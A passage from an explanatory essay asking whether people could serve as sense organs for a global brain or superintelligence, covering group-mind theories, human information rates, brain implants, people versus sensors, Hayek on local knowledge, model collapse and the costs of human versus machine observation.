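Robert Rupert, another philosopher, is more sceptical about group minds. He asks whether a group's supposed thoughts explain anything that the thoughts and messages of its members don't already explain. He also describes a cognitive system as a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that work together in different combinations on many kinds of task. Human memory qualifies as part of such a system because it contributes to speaking, planning, recognising faces and other tasks. A commuter whose phone helps to estimate traffic speeds contributes to only one task, and we can explain the estimate without mentioning a group's thoughts.

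In *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2008), Itiel Dror and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argue that thinking is a mental state, so only a system with mental states can think. No current network is known to meet this condition. People can do more by handing work to computers and to one another, but this doesn't turn the computers, or the whole network, into a thinker. Dror and Harnad call the web a "Cognitive Commons", where people's minds can work together without becoming parts of a bigger one. For Harnad, having a mental state means feeling something, so a network could think only if it felt something, and we don't know how to find out whether it does.

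### A new evolutionary individual

Several times in the history of life, independent units have become parts of a larger individual, as when single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing interdependence could make people and AI parts of a larger individual too. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this with the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. Mitochondria, the descendants of one of those microbes, supply our cells with energy but can no longer live independently.

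For a connected person to count as part of the network, natural selection has to be able to act on the two as a unit. Mutual dependence isn't enough. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) explains how this could happen without physical fusion. If children received devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices, they would inherit the partnership as well as their parents' traits. If some families' devices were better at noticing illness early, and more of those families' children survived as a result, the better algorithms would spread along with the families. Rainey argues that customs or institutions could impose this pattern of inheritance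 from outside.

The commuter and her phone don't meet these conditions. She replaces the phone every few years, and her daughter will start with a new account instead of a copy of her mother's. A planet-wide network meets them even less well, because there is only one, or at most a few, and it has no offspring. Schneider herself says that a global brain would develop through market forces, computing costs and regulation, and that this isn't a Darwinian process. Rainey's mechanism would be more likely to create millions of small human–AI individuals than one global individual.

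But failing this test doesn't rule out being part of a global brain. A mule is usually sterile, but its heart is still part of the mule. We also can't infer much about whether a system thinks from whether it meets the conditions for natural selection. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation a human–AI evolutionary individual would need to be a cognitive individual too.

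### Three people compared

The table applies these tests to the commuter with her phone, an observer hired by an AI agent to look at the underpass, and a person with a hypothetical two-way implant. All day, the implant carries signals between her brain and a company's servers, which use her brain's responses in their own computations.

| Test | Phone user | Hired observer | Person with a two-way implant |
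|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way feedback | Passes | Passes during the job | Passes |
| Otto's conditions, turned round: the network relies on her and accepts her information without checking | Fails | Mostly fails: the agent needs her once and asks for proof | Could pass |
| Mark of the cognitive | She passes, but the network may not | She passes, but the network may not | She passes, but the network may not |
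| The whole system takes responsibility for what she reports | Fails if the company treats her as an outside source | Fails if the agent blames her for errors | Could pass |
| Near-decomposability | Usually outside | Outside, except perhaps during the job | Inside if this link outweighs her others |
| Markov blanket | Outside or on the edge, depending on the model | Outside or on the edge, depending on the model | Outside, on the edge or inside, depending on the model |
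| Theiner's test: replacing her changes how the group works | Fails | Usually fails | Passes if she and the system have adapted to each other |
| Rupert's test: she contributes to many kinds of task | Fails | Fails | Could pass |
| Harnad's test: the network has felt states | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| New evolutionary individual | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless her children inherit the arrangement |

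The feedback test is the only one the phone user clearly passes, and it is the one Schneider relies on. The implant user has a much better claim to be part of the network, but mostly because the example assumes that the network is closely linked to her brain and regularly uses it. A person whose implant only let her move a cursor would fail most of the same tests.

The hired observer is the most like a sense organ, because the agent directs what she looks at. But her connection lasts perhaps an hour, and anyone else nearby could have done the job. The implant user is the most likely to be part of the system, but she could pass the tests without being a sensor. The company might use her brain to judge photographs, choose between plans or resolve disagreements between its agents.

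### Consciousness in wholes and parts

A global brain could also be conscious, and some theories imply that this would affect the people in it. Eric Schwitzgebel made the best-known argument of this kind in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. He argues that if it is true, consciousness probably depends on how matter is organised, and we have no good reason to think that only compact bodies made of nerve cells can be conscious.

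Eric Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose brains are spread across detached limbs that communicate by light, and others whose heads contain colonies of ants instead of nerve cells. If they behaved as intelligently as we do, it would seem prejudiced to deny that they were conscious. But the United States is also made up of hundreds of millions of people who exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors its surroundings, protects itself and represents its own condition. A materialist who accepts that the aliens are conscious therefore needs a reason to deny that the country is.

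We could take this as evidence that large groups are conscious, or as a reason to doubt materialism or our judgements about the aliens. Schwitzgebel's own recent work favours caution. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, such as the unity of everything a person experiences at one moment. He argues that we don't know which are essential, so we can't use them to decide which AI systems are conscious.

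*Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a reason to exclude the country. It defines Φ (phi) as the amount of information a system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. Under its exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the commuter's brain has a Φ of 10 and a network that includes it has a Φ of 2. She would be conscious and the network wouldn't. If closer links raised the network's Φ to 12, the network would become conscious and she would stop having experiences of her own, even if she still walked and talked.

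Schwitzgebel finds rules of this kind implausible, because they imply that a small change in the connections between people could end their consciousness without noticeably changing what they do. Integrated information theory is controversial among neuroscientists. Even its supporters generally assign very little integrated information to ordinary digital computers, whatever programs they run, so a global brain made mostly of data centres might never have more of it than the people connected to it.

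Schneider uses neither idea as a premise. She defines a global brain by what it does, so a network could meet her definition without having any conscious experience, and people could be parts of it whether or not they kept their own. The sense-organ claim doesn't require consciousness either, because a system that isn't conscious can still have a part that senses, as a thermostat has a thermometer.

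## How much a person can report compared with a machine sensor

A thermostat needs only one number from its thermometer. A person can report almost anything she notices, but only slowly. We can compare the two kinds of report by measuring both in bits. If the commuter is equally likely to be at any of eight bus stops, three yes-or-no questions are enough to find her, so naming the stop conveys 3 bits. If she named a new stop every two seconds, her *information rate* would be 1.5 bits per second.

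An unlikely message carries more information than a likely one. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. If the underpass floods on one day in 100, "it's flooded" carries 6.6 bits about its state, while "it's clear" carries only about 0.014.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists seem to rely on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister told *The Transmitter* that a typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and choosing one of them takes about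 10 bits.

The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. A typist who hits a key slightly harder than usual hasn't typed a different letter, so the extra force adds nothing to the estimate.

The rate is also low in a memory sport where competitors study a shuffled pack of cards and later recall the order, so slow fingers don't explain the result. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other activities.

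| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

A person's senses take in far more information than the person can report. One colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million in each eye have a capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather roughly 100 million times as much information as a person uses.

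The figure of 10 is a rough average, and some activities in the table are three to five times faster, but that variation is tiny compared with a ratio of 100 million.

A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the *New York Times* that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks (Zimmer 2024). He and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

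Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, offers a calculation in the same spirit. If each of 14 major groups of joints can be in any of ten positions, and we record them ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This overestimates the information, because joints don't move independently. A bent knee, for example, makes some hip positions much more likely. Still, controlling a body clearly takes more than 10 bits per second, and the commuter can't put most of that information into words. If she trips, she can report that she tripped, but not the dozens of small corrections that kept her upright. The motion sensor in her phone may record some of them without her help.

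People also tend to overestimate how much they have seen. The commuter may feel that she saw the whole street in detail, but her vision is sharp only near the centre of her gaze. She may never have noticed the colour of the van behind the flooded car, so she couldn't report it if someone asked later.

### Faster figures for speech

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found a higher figure of about 39 bits per second for speech in each of the 17 languages they compared. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language. Languages with less information per syllable are spoken faster. To reach 39 bits per second, a speaker needs nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits per syllable and about five at 8 bits.

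Much of this difference from the typist comes from context. *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was, given up to half a minute of earlier conversation. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, but it is much less surprising after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". With this context, English conversation carried about 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second. The estimate would be too high if people predict words better than the model does, and too low if they do worse.

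Zheng and Meister get the same 13 bits a second from a different calculation, based on a comfortable speaking rate of 160 words a minute. Thirteen is the better estimate of what a speaker adds for a listener who already knows the subject. The figure of 39 is closer to what a listener would need to identify the syllables with little help from context.

### Brain implants

Elon Musk has described his brain implant company, Neuralink, as a response to a "bandwidth problem", saying that people can't communicate with computers fast enough through their fingers. Zheng and Meister call this belief the Musk illusion. They suggest that he use a telephone instead, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even with an implant.

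Published rates for implants are so far consistent with their prediction. The table converts text to bits as it does for the typist, at 1 bit per character and five characters per word.

| Year of report | What the user did | Reported speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Imagined writing by hand | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| 2023 | Tried to speak | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
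| 2024 | Moved a cursor to targets on a grid | 8 bits per second | 8 |
| 2025 | Tried to speak, in daily use at home | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |

Errors lower some of the real rates. The 2023 system got about a quarter of the words wrong when it could choose from a large vocabulary. The 2025 system, from the University of California, Davis, was slightly slower but got about 99% of words right in formal tests. Its user relied on it for nearly two years. Neuralink itself reported the cursor result, which is for its first patient. The company said its engineers reached about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse.

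Brain-computer interfaces that don't need surgery can be much slower than a mouse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for one such interface and about 5 to 6 for a mouse.

Even a few bits per second can restore conversation for someone who can't speak or move, but none of these implants would be faster than a phone for the commuter, who can do both.

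Few people have an implanted brain–computer interface. Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 people who had taken part in trials of these implants by the end of 2023. In January 2026, Neuralink said 21 people had joined its trials. Other companies and universities have added more, but the total is still tiny compared with the billions of people who own phones.

Most of these implants only read signals from the brain, but some experimental ones also stimulate it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh reported that a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm through an implant that also gave him a sense of touch. The feedback cut his median time for a set of tasks from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. In Schneider's terms, it made him a d-node in the system that moved the arm.

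Far more medical implants today are used mainly to send information into people than to get it out. Cochlear implants, for example, restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve, and more than a million had been fitted by 2022.

### What a faster implant would change

More electrodes don't automatically let a person say more. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes between the signals a device can record, what software can infer from them, and what the user would confirm as her own message. An implant might detect that the commuter has a particular word in mind, but she might be considering several words or have decided not to say that one.

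In 2025, Paradromics reported a rate of more than 200 bits per second from an implant in sheep. The researchers played sounds to the sheep and identified the sounds from their brain activity. The result shows that an implant can carry far more than 10 bits per second, but the information was about the sounds, not about anything the sheep chose to communicate. Reading the commuter's auditory cortex in this way would give a network information about the sounds around her, which it could also get from the microphone in her phone.

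Jiang expects early improvements to come from bypassing damaged nerves, reducing errors and predicting what users want to say. After that, the limit would increasingly be how fast people can decide what they mean. Jiang bases this argument on how brains and bodies work together, and accepts that nobody has measured the speed of a person's inner stream of plans or meanings. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought.

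Even a real increase in output rate would speed up only part of the task. Suppose the commuter takes 30 seconds to notice the flood and judge its depth, and her warning contains 20 bits. At 10 bits per second, she needs another 2 seconds to send it. An implant that doubled her output rate would reduce the total from 32 seconds to 31. She would still have to be at the underpass and pay attention, and she could still be wrong about the depth.

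### Eight billion people and 16,000 cameras

If all 8 billion people reported at 10 bits per second, together they would produce

8 billion × 10 = 80 billion bits per second

Streaming high-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second, according to Zimmer. At that rate, 16,000 cameras would produce as much data as all of humanity. In 2019, the research firm IHS Markit forecast that there would be more than a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021. A billion cameras streaming at this rate would produce over 60,000 times as much data as humanity.

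The comparison depends heavily on whether the video is compressed, as streaming video is. Uncompressed video at the same resolution, with 30 frames a second and 24 bits per pixel, takes about 1.5 billion bits per second, so only 54 cameras would match what humanity can report. Those 54 feeds carry as many bits as the 16,000 compressed streams but show far less of the world.

Video can be compressed because most of each frame repeats the one before, and one part of a wall looks much like another. The figure of 10 bits per second for people leaves out this kind of repetition, so it is a very different quantity from a camera's output and can't be compared with it directly.

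A fairer comparison asks how much each source reveals about a particular question. Suppose a map service wants to know once a day whether the underpass is flooded, and it floods on one day in 100. The average information in the answer is

0.99 × 0.014 + 0.01 × 6.6 ≈ 0.08 bits

A camera there would send 432 billion bits a day to supply this 0.08 bits. The commuter could give the same answer in four words, or about 16 bits at Bergey and DeDeo's average. She has left out the passing cars, the changing light and the pigeons, and kept the fact that matters to other drivers.

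When she chooses what to report, she discards details that might matter later. If an insurer asks which car entered the water first, her sentence doesn't contain the answer, though the recording may. She also sends nothing on most days, which doesn't mean the road is clear, since she may have stayed at home.

Software can select too. Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition program that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It reduced an image of about 1.2 million bits to about 10 bits, a ratio of 120,000 to one. But people had chosen the categories in advance, whereas the commuter can report something nobody made a category for, such as a swan blocking the bus lane. Current AI models can also describe a picture in their own words, although the errors in counting and seeing described earlier make some of those descriptions unreliable.

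Adding up people's reporting rates also exaggerates what humanity could report. If 500 drivers describe the same flood, the later reports confirm it but add little. And nobody can observe the world and write about it at full speed all day.

### Transducers and interpreters

Selection also affects whether a person can be a transducer at all. The word can mean anything that turns events into signals, but cognitive scientists often use it more strictly. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn reserved it for a component that converts physical events into symbols in a fixed way, whatever the system believes or wants. The commuter's expectations may affect where she looks, but they don't change how the cells in her retina respond to the light that reaches them.

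Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) describes three stages, starting with transducers, which pass signals to *input systems*. These identify what is in front of a person. Her other beliefs have little effect on them, which is why two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal after she has measured them and found them equal. *Central systems* then combine the result with everything else she knows to form her beliefs.

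The commuter's message about the underpass comes from the last stage. If she hears that the council pumped out the water this morning, she may look at the same brown puddle and write that the road is wet but passable. A camera pointed at that puddle would produce the same picture whether or not the council had pumped. Strictly speaking, the phone's camera is a transducer and her eyes contain transducers, but she is an interpreter.

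A person's report can contain a lot of interpretation. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. The average answer was about 41 miles per hour when the verb in the question was "smashed" and 34 when it was "hit". A machine sensor's reading should never depend on the wording of a question.

If the 2022 announcement of Schneider's lecture used "sensory transducers" in this strict sense, its claim would be false of anyone who reports what she sees, though it could still be true in the looser sense. Real sense organs also do more than transduce, since circuits in the retina compress the picture at least tenfold before it leaves the eye. But a network that relied on people's reports would receive conclusions instead of measurements, and to use them well it would have to account for what those people already believed.

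Devices can interpret as well. In 2023, a Reddit user photographed a deliberately blurred picture of the Moon with a Samsung phone, and the phone added surface detail missing from the picture because its software had been trained on images of the Moon. As more cameras use AI to improve their pictures, fewer will be transducers in Pylyshyn's sense.

### People and devices compared

| | Person who reports | Phone or camera |
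|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wherever she is, while she is awake and paying attention | Wherever someone puts or carries it, day and night |
| Reliability | Varies with attention, memory and the question | Steady for what it measures, until it drifts or breaks |
| Honesty | Can lie or repeat a rumour | Doesn't lie, but people can stage what it records or alter the data |
| Delay | From seconds to years | Usually seconds or less |
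| Access to places | Homes, meetings and other places where people may object to recording | Orbit, the deep sea, the inside of a reactor |
| Inner states | Can say what she feels, wants or plans | Measures outward signs, such as heart rate |

The long delay in people's reports has one advantage. The commuter can describe something that happened last week even if nobody recorded it.

People can also notice things that nobody set out to measure. In 1981, Sandra Ford, a technician at the US Centers for Disease Control, handled requests for a rarely used drug. She noticed that doctors were ordering it for young men with no known reason to need it, and told her superiors. Her observation was one of the first signs of AIDS. A computer could have counted the orders, but only if someone had already suspected that the count mattered.

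Devices are harder to mislead with a rumour than people are, but they can still be deceived. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a small cart with 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on nearly empty streets. The phones had measured their positions correctly, but the inference that slow phones meant slow cars was wrong, and one person on the pavement could have corrected it.

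A person's clearest advantage over a sensor is access to their own mind. Doctors usually ask patients to rate pain from 0 to 10 because they have no instrument that measures it directly. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues used brain scans to distinguish painful heat from harmless warmth with over 90% accuracy. But they identified the relevant brain activity by comparing scans with people's own ratings, so the method depended on reports. It also worked for one kind of pain in a laboratory, and is far from a general measure of suffering.

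People know less about why they do things. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked, so a count of their choices revealed more about the effect than their explanations did.

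## Whether a superintelligence would still need people as inputs

A superintelligence could build more sensors than today's AI services have and would misread fewer of their signals. Anyone who expects people to remain its sense organs therefore needs to explain why it would keep asking them for information.

### Contact with the world

In a 2010 paper on how AI might become superintelligent, David Chalmers discussed growing AI systems inside a simulated world, where people could study them before letting them interact with the real one. Heylighen replied in 2012, in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, that a system cut off in this way would never become superintelligent. He holds that intelligence grows out of rich, constant interaction between a body and its surroundings. An infant, for example, learns what a cup is by grabbing it, dropping it and drinking from it. Heylighen concluded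 that superhuman intelligence can arise only from a distributed network of people, computers and other technologies.

His claim about contact has unexpected support from Rich Sutton, who helped found *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton wants AI to learn from its own experience rather than from people, but he also thinks the world is far more complex than any simulator. If so, an AI would have to keep observing the world to correct its picture of it.

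Some subjects can be learned with much less contact with the world than others. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games (recounted in Exame's *Quem é David Silver*, 2026). The rules of Go are complete, so a computer can use them to produce all the experience it needs, but it can't work out from any set of rules whether an underpass is flooded this morning.

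Language models are harder for Heylighen to explain, because they learned a great deal about cups without touching one. He could reply that the models learned indirectly from the physical experience of the people who wrote the text. That is fair, but a superintelligence could learn from the same text and collect any other data it needed itself.

If Heylighen is right, a superintelligence needs sensors and some way to act, but nothing in his argument requires them to be human. A camera or a robot's fingertip is also in contact with the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) imagine a scientific AI agent that monitors environmental sensors, operates a telescope and controls a robotic arm in a laboratory. Heylighen himself had already written in 1997 that the global brain could gather information without human users.

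Replacing people takes more than cameras. In that paper, Heylighen counted the decoding of signals as part of the senses, since seeing requires a visual cortex as well as a retina. Billions of people already have both, along with working hands, and building as many capable robots could take decades. This is a good reason to expect a growing AI system to rely on people for a while, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence that has had time to build its own equipment.

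### Knowledge of time and place

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to think that no central system can do without people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central economic planning on the ground that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which cargo vessels are about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Statistics leave out such facts because their compilers have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to a particular decision.

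Hayek thought society could use this knowledge only if the people who had it made the decisions or actively cooperated in them, not if they just reported it to the centre. The shipper fills the empty hold himself and learns from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. If Hayek's argument applied to a superintelligence, it would support a lasting need for people, but it would also suggest that the system should let them make decisions rather than use them as sense organs.

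Some local knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. A baker can feel when dough is ready but can't explain how, so she can't pass this knowledge on in a report. A camera and a pressure sensor might still pick up some of it as she works.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask when AI would overturn Hayek's conclusion. They argue that AI can turn local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere, and that it lets a central office process far more data at once. A shopkeeper used to know which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from checkout data.

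They set out the second change in a model of a company with *N* similar local managers. Headquarters can handle the affairs of only *K* of them. Coordination by headquarters makes a manager's extra effort λ times as productive, and α is the share of its uncoordinated value that she could achieve alone. Once local knowledge can travel, central ownership produces more in total if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

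For ten cafés whose managers could achieve half the value alone, α is 0.5. If headquarters can handle five cafés, coordination has to make effort about 3.2 times as productive to meet the formula's condition for central ownership. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, 1.6 times is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may be better even when the productivity gain is smaller.

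In the 1980s, shop managers at Mrs. Fields Cookies followed a computer system's instructions on when to mix dough, which biscuits to push and when to hand out free samples, based on live forecasts of customer numbers. The company's co-founder Debbi Fields said that the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". The system had taken over the managers' decisions, but people still had to bake, so it relied on managers more for physical work than for information.

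AI can also capture tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but can't explain. In a 2025 study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant trained on past conversations raised productivity by 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained most, apparently because the assistant passed on the best workers' habits. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) treats the ability to acquire tacit knowledge as the main difference between AI and earlier automation. However, according to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for letting people's AI agents exchange such knowledge for them, AI handles written knowledge well but has done little to help tacit knowledge pass between people.

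Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in reading faces and voices, in rare cases with little data, and in knowing their own unusual tastes. They expect these advantages to shrink as AI improves. They also note that a distant controller can be too slow, which is why a rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself. But the rover is a machine, so decisions that must be made locally don't have to be made by people.

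The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could instead decentralize business decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that tacit knowledge often sits at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out much of the local work. A restaurant owner with a powerful AI could forecast demand and manage stock without a head office. This scenario depends on many people having access to such AI and keeping control of it. They would then be using the AI to run their own businesses rather than serving as its sensors.

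### What people want

A system that serves people has to find out what they want, and it can't simply replace them with better instruments for that. Silver and Sutton expect AI to outgrow human data, but in their proposal people still report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they feel after exercise or how much their head hurts. The AI learns mostly from measurements such as heart rate and sleep, and occasional reports of satisfaction correct its choice of what to aim for, so a little human input could guide a lot of learning done without people.

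A superintelligence might need even less input from people, because it could predict many of their wishes from past behaviour. If it knew the commuter well enough, it wouldn't have to ask whether she wanted to avoid the flood. But even with better data, predictions couldn't replace people's answers in cases where those answers count because people have the right to decide. A correct guess about how the commuter would vote doesn't count as her vote, and a surgeon who correctly guesses that a patient would agree to an operation still doesn't have the patient's consent.

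This is the best reason to expect people to remain a source of input permanently, and it could make the first added premise true. If a superintelligence did all the work, the commuter might do nothing for it except tell it what she wanted. But she would be the person it served rather than its sense organ, like a patient who describes a pain to her doctor.

The reason also disappears if the system stops serving people. An autonomous global brain would need to know what people wanted only if they could help it or get in its way.

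### The fear of model collapse

For a time, research on training data seemed to show that AI would always need fresh human material. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models got worse when each was trained on the previous one's output, an effect they called *model collapse*. In one example, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth generation.

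When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of sentences, and a model writes 100 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the successor can't learn the phrase from those sentences, and neither can any later model in the chain. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer things.

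The result depends on throwing the original data away. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found much less damage when they kept 10% of it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, compared *replacing* the old data in each generation with *adding* the new output to everything collected so far. They proved what happens in a simple statistical case, a linear model fitted to noisy data. With replacement, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first model. With accumulation, it is the first model's error multiplied by

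1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

If each generation of models adds its output to the existing training data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however many generations follow. After ten generations, it is 1.55 times the original, compared with 10 times if each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. The original human data still matters, but companies can store it, so model collapse doesn't show that they need people to keep writing.

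An archive can't include information about a flood that happened this morning, and mixing old and new text can't fill that gap. A model needs outside information to learn about the flood, and a camera can supply it as well as a person can.

### Experience in place of examples

Silver and Sutton argue that reliance on human data also limits AI's progress. They say developers have used up or will soon use up most of the material in mathematics, programming and science that is good enough to improve a strong model. A model that learns only from human experts also can't discover anything its teachers would fail to appreciate. They want AI agents to learn over years by acting and observing the results.

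Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs, so no person had to mark them.

This works where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. No such test exists for whether a eulogy is good or a custody arrangement is fair. Silver and Sutton reply that the world has many measurable results, such as exam marks, energy use and profits. But a measure can improve without serving its purpose, as when a school raises its marks by excluding weak pupils, and someone has to notice when that happens. Silver and Sutton admit that their method doesn't guarantee that an AI's goals will match people's.

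*Synthetic data*, which a computer generates for training, can also reduce how much AI needs from people. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested it on factual text. A model trained once on each of ten rewordings of the text scored 28.9% on a quiz, while one trained ten times on the original scored 23.8%. The facts still came from people, and the rewording only helped the model learn them. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital, because they want agents to learn from the world itself. Silver and Sutton expect a capable agent to outgrow any fixed method of generating such data.

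Investors have put large sums into learning without human examples. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to apply this approach to knowledge in general. Exame reports that the company raised $1.1 billion without an established product, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts its value at $5 billion. This funding is not yet evidence that the approach works outside games and proofs.

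### What leading models still take from people

The most advanced models of 2026 still build on human data, though outsiders don't know how much. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, lists public internet text, licensed material, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who agreed to share them, and synthetic data. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 lists similar sources. As far as is publicly known, neither company has disclosed the proportions for these models or their 2026 successors. The European Union requires makers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but under its template they only have to report amounts in very broad ranges.

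AI developers' spending gives a rough measure of their demand for human examples. Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade material for these developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. The filmed chores and recorded office work described earlier meet the same demand. Spending on this scale shows that developers still have a use for human examples, and it suggests that free text from the web no longer gives them what they want.

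Published work from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how the two kinds of training fit together. DeepSeek first trained a model on 14.8 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then rewarded a version called R1-Zero for correct answers, without showing it any human reasoning. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek gave the released version some readable examples first. People had supplied most of the starting knowledge, and they were needed again mainly to make the model's reasoning easier to read.

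None of this makes the writers and contractors live sensors, since most of them did their part before the model went into use.

### The price of an observation

For live observations, the choice between a person and a device is largely a matter of cost. A company that wants to save money will use a person when a useful observation from her costs less than one from a device:

cost per useful observation = total cost ÷ number of observations that are good enough to use

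In an invented example, a city wants to check one storm drain twice a year and an underpass every ten minutes. A visit to the drain costs $20, and a guard who watches the underpass day and night costs $20 an hour. A camera at either place costs $200 a year, including installation and repairs. People give a usable answer 80% of the time, and cameras do so 95% of the time.

| | Drain, 2 checks a year | Underpass, 52,560 checks a year |
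|---|---|---|
| Person, total cost | $40 | $175,200 |
| Person, per useful observation | $25 | $4.17 |
| Camera, total cost | $200 | $200 |
| Camera, per useful observation | $105 | $0.004 |

Sending a person is much cheaper at the drain, while a camera is about a thousand times cheaper at the underpass. A camera costs the same however often it is used, but the city pays for each visit to the drain. At these prices, a camera is cheaper at the drain if the city checks it at least nine times a year. If the camera's yearly cost fell to $20, it would be cheaper even for one check a year.

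Some real sensors have fallen in price by more than that. The laser scanner on Google's early self-driving cars cost about $75,000. In late 2024, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced a scanner for ordinary cars at under $200. Unlike the new one, the older scanner scanned all the way around the car, but even several of the new ones would cost far less.

Rare inspections may not be a safe job for people, because a machine that moves between sites, unlike a fixed device, can work constantly even if each site rarely needs it. Suppose the city has 1,000 such drains and a drone that costs $10,000 a year to run. The drone could make all 2,000 checks for $5 each, or $5.26 per useful observation, which is cheaper than the $25 visitor. Robots still fail at most household tasks, but looking into a drain is easier than a task like folding a shirt.

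The commuter's reports cost less than the paid visitor's because she passes the underpass anyway, and a superintelligence might go on accepting them simply because they were almost free. However, reports from a self-driving taxi on the same road would also be almost free, since its passengers have already paid for the trip and its cameras are always on.

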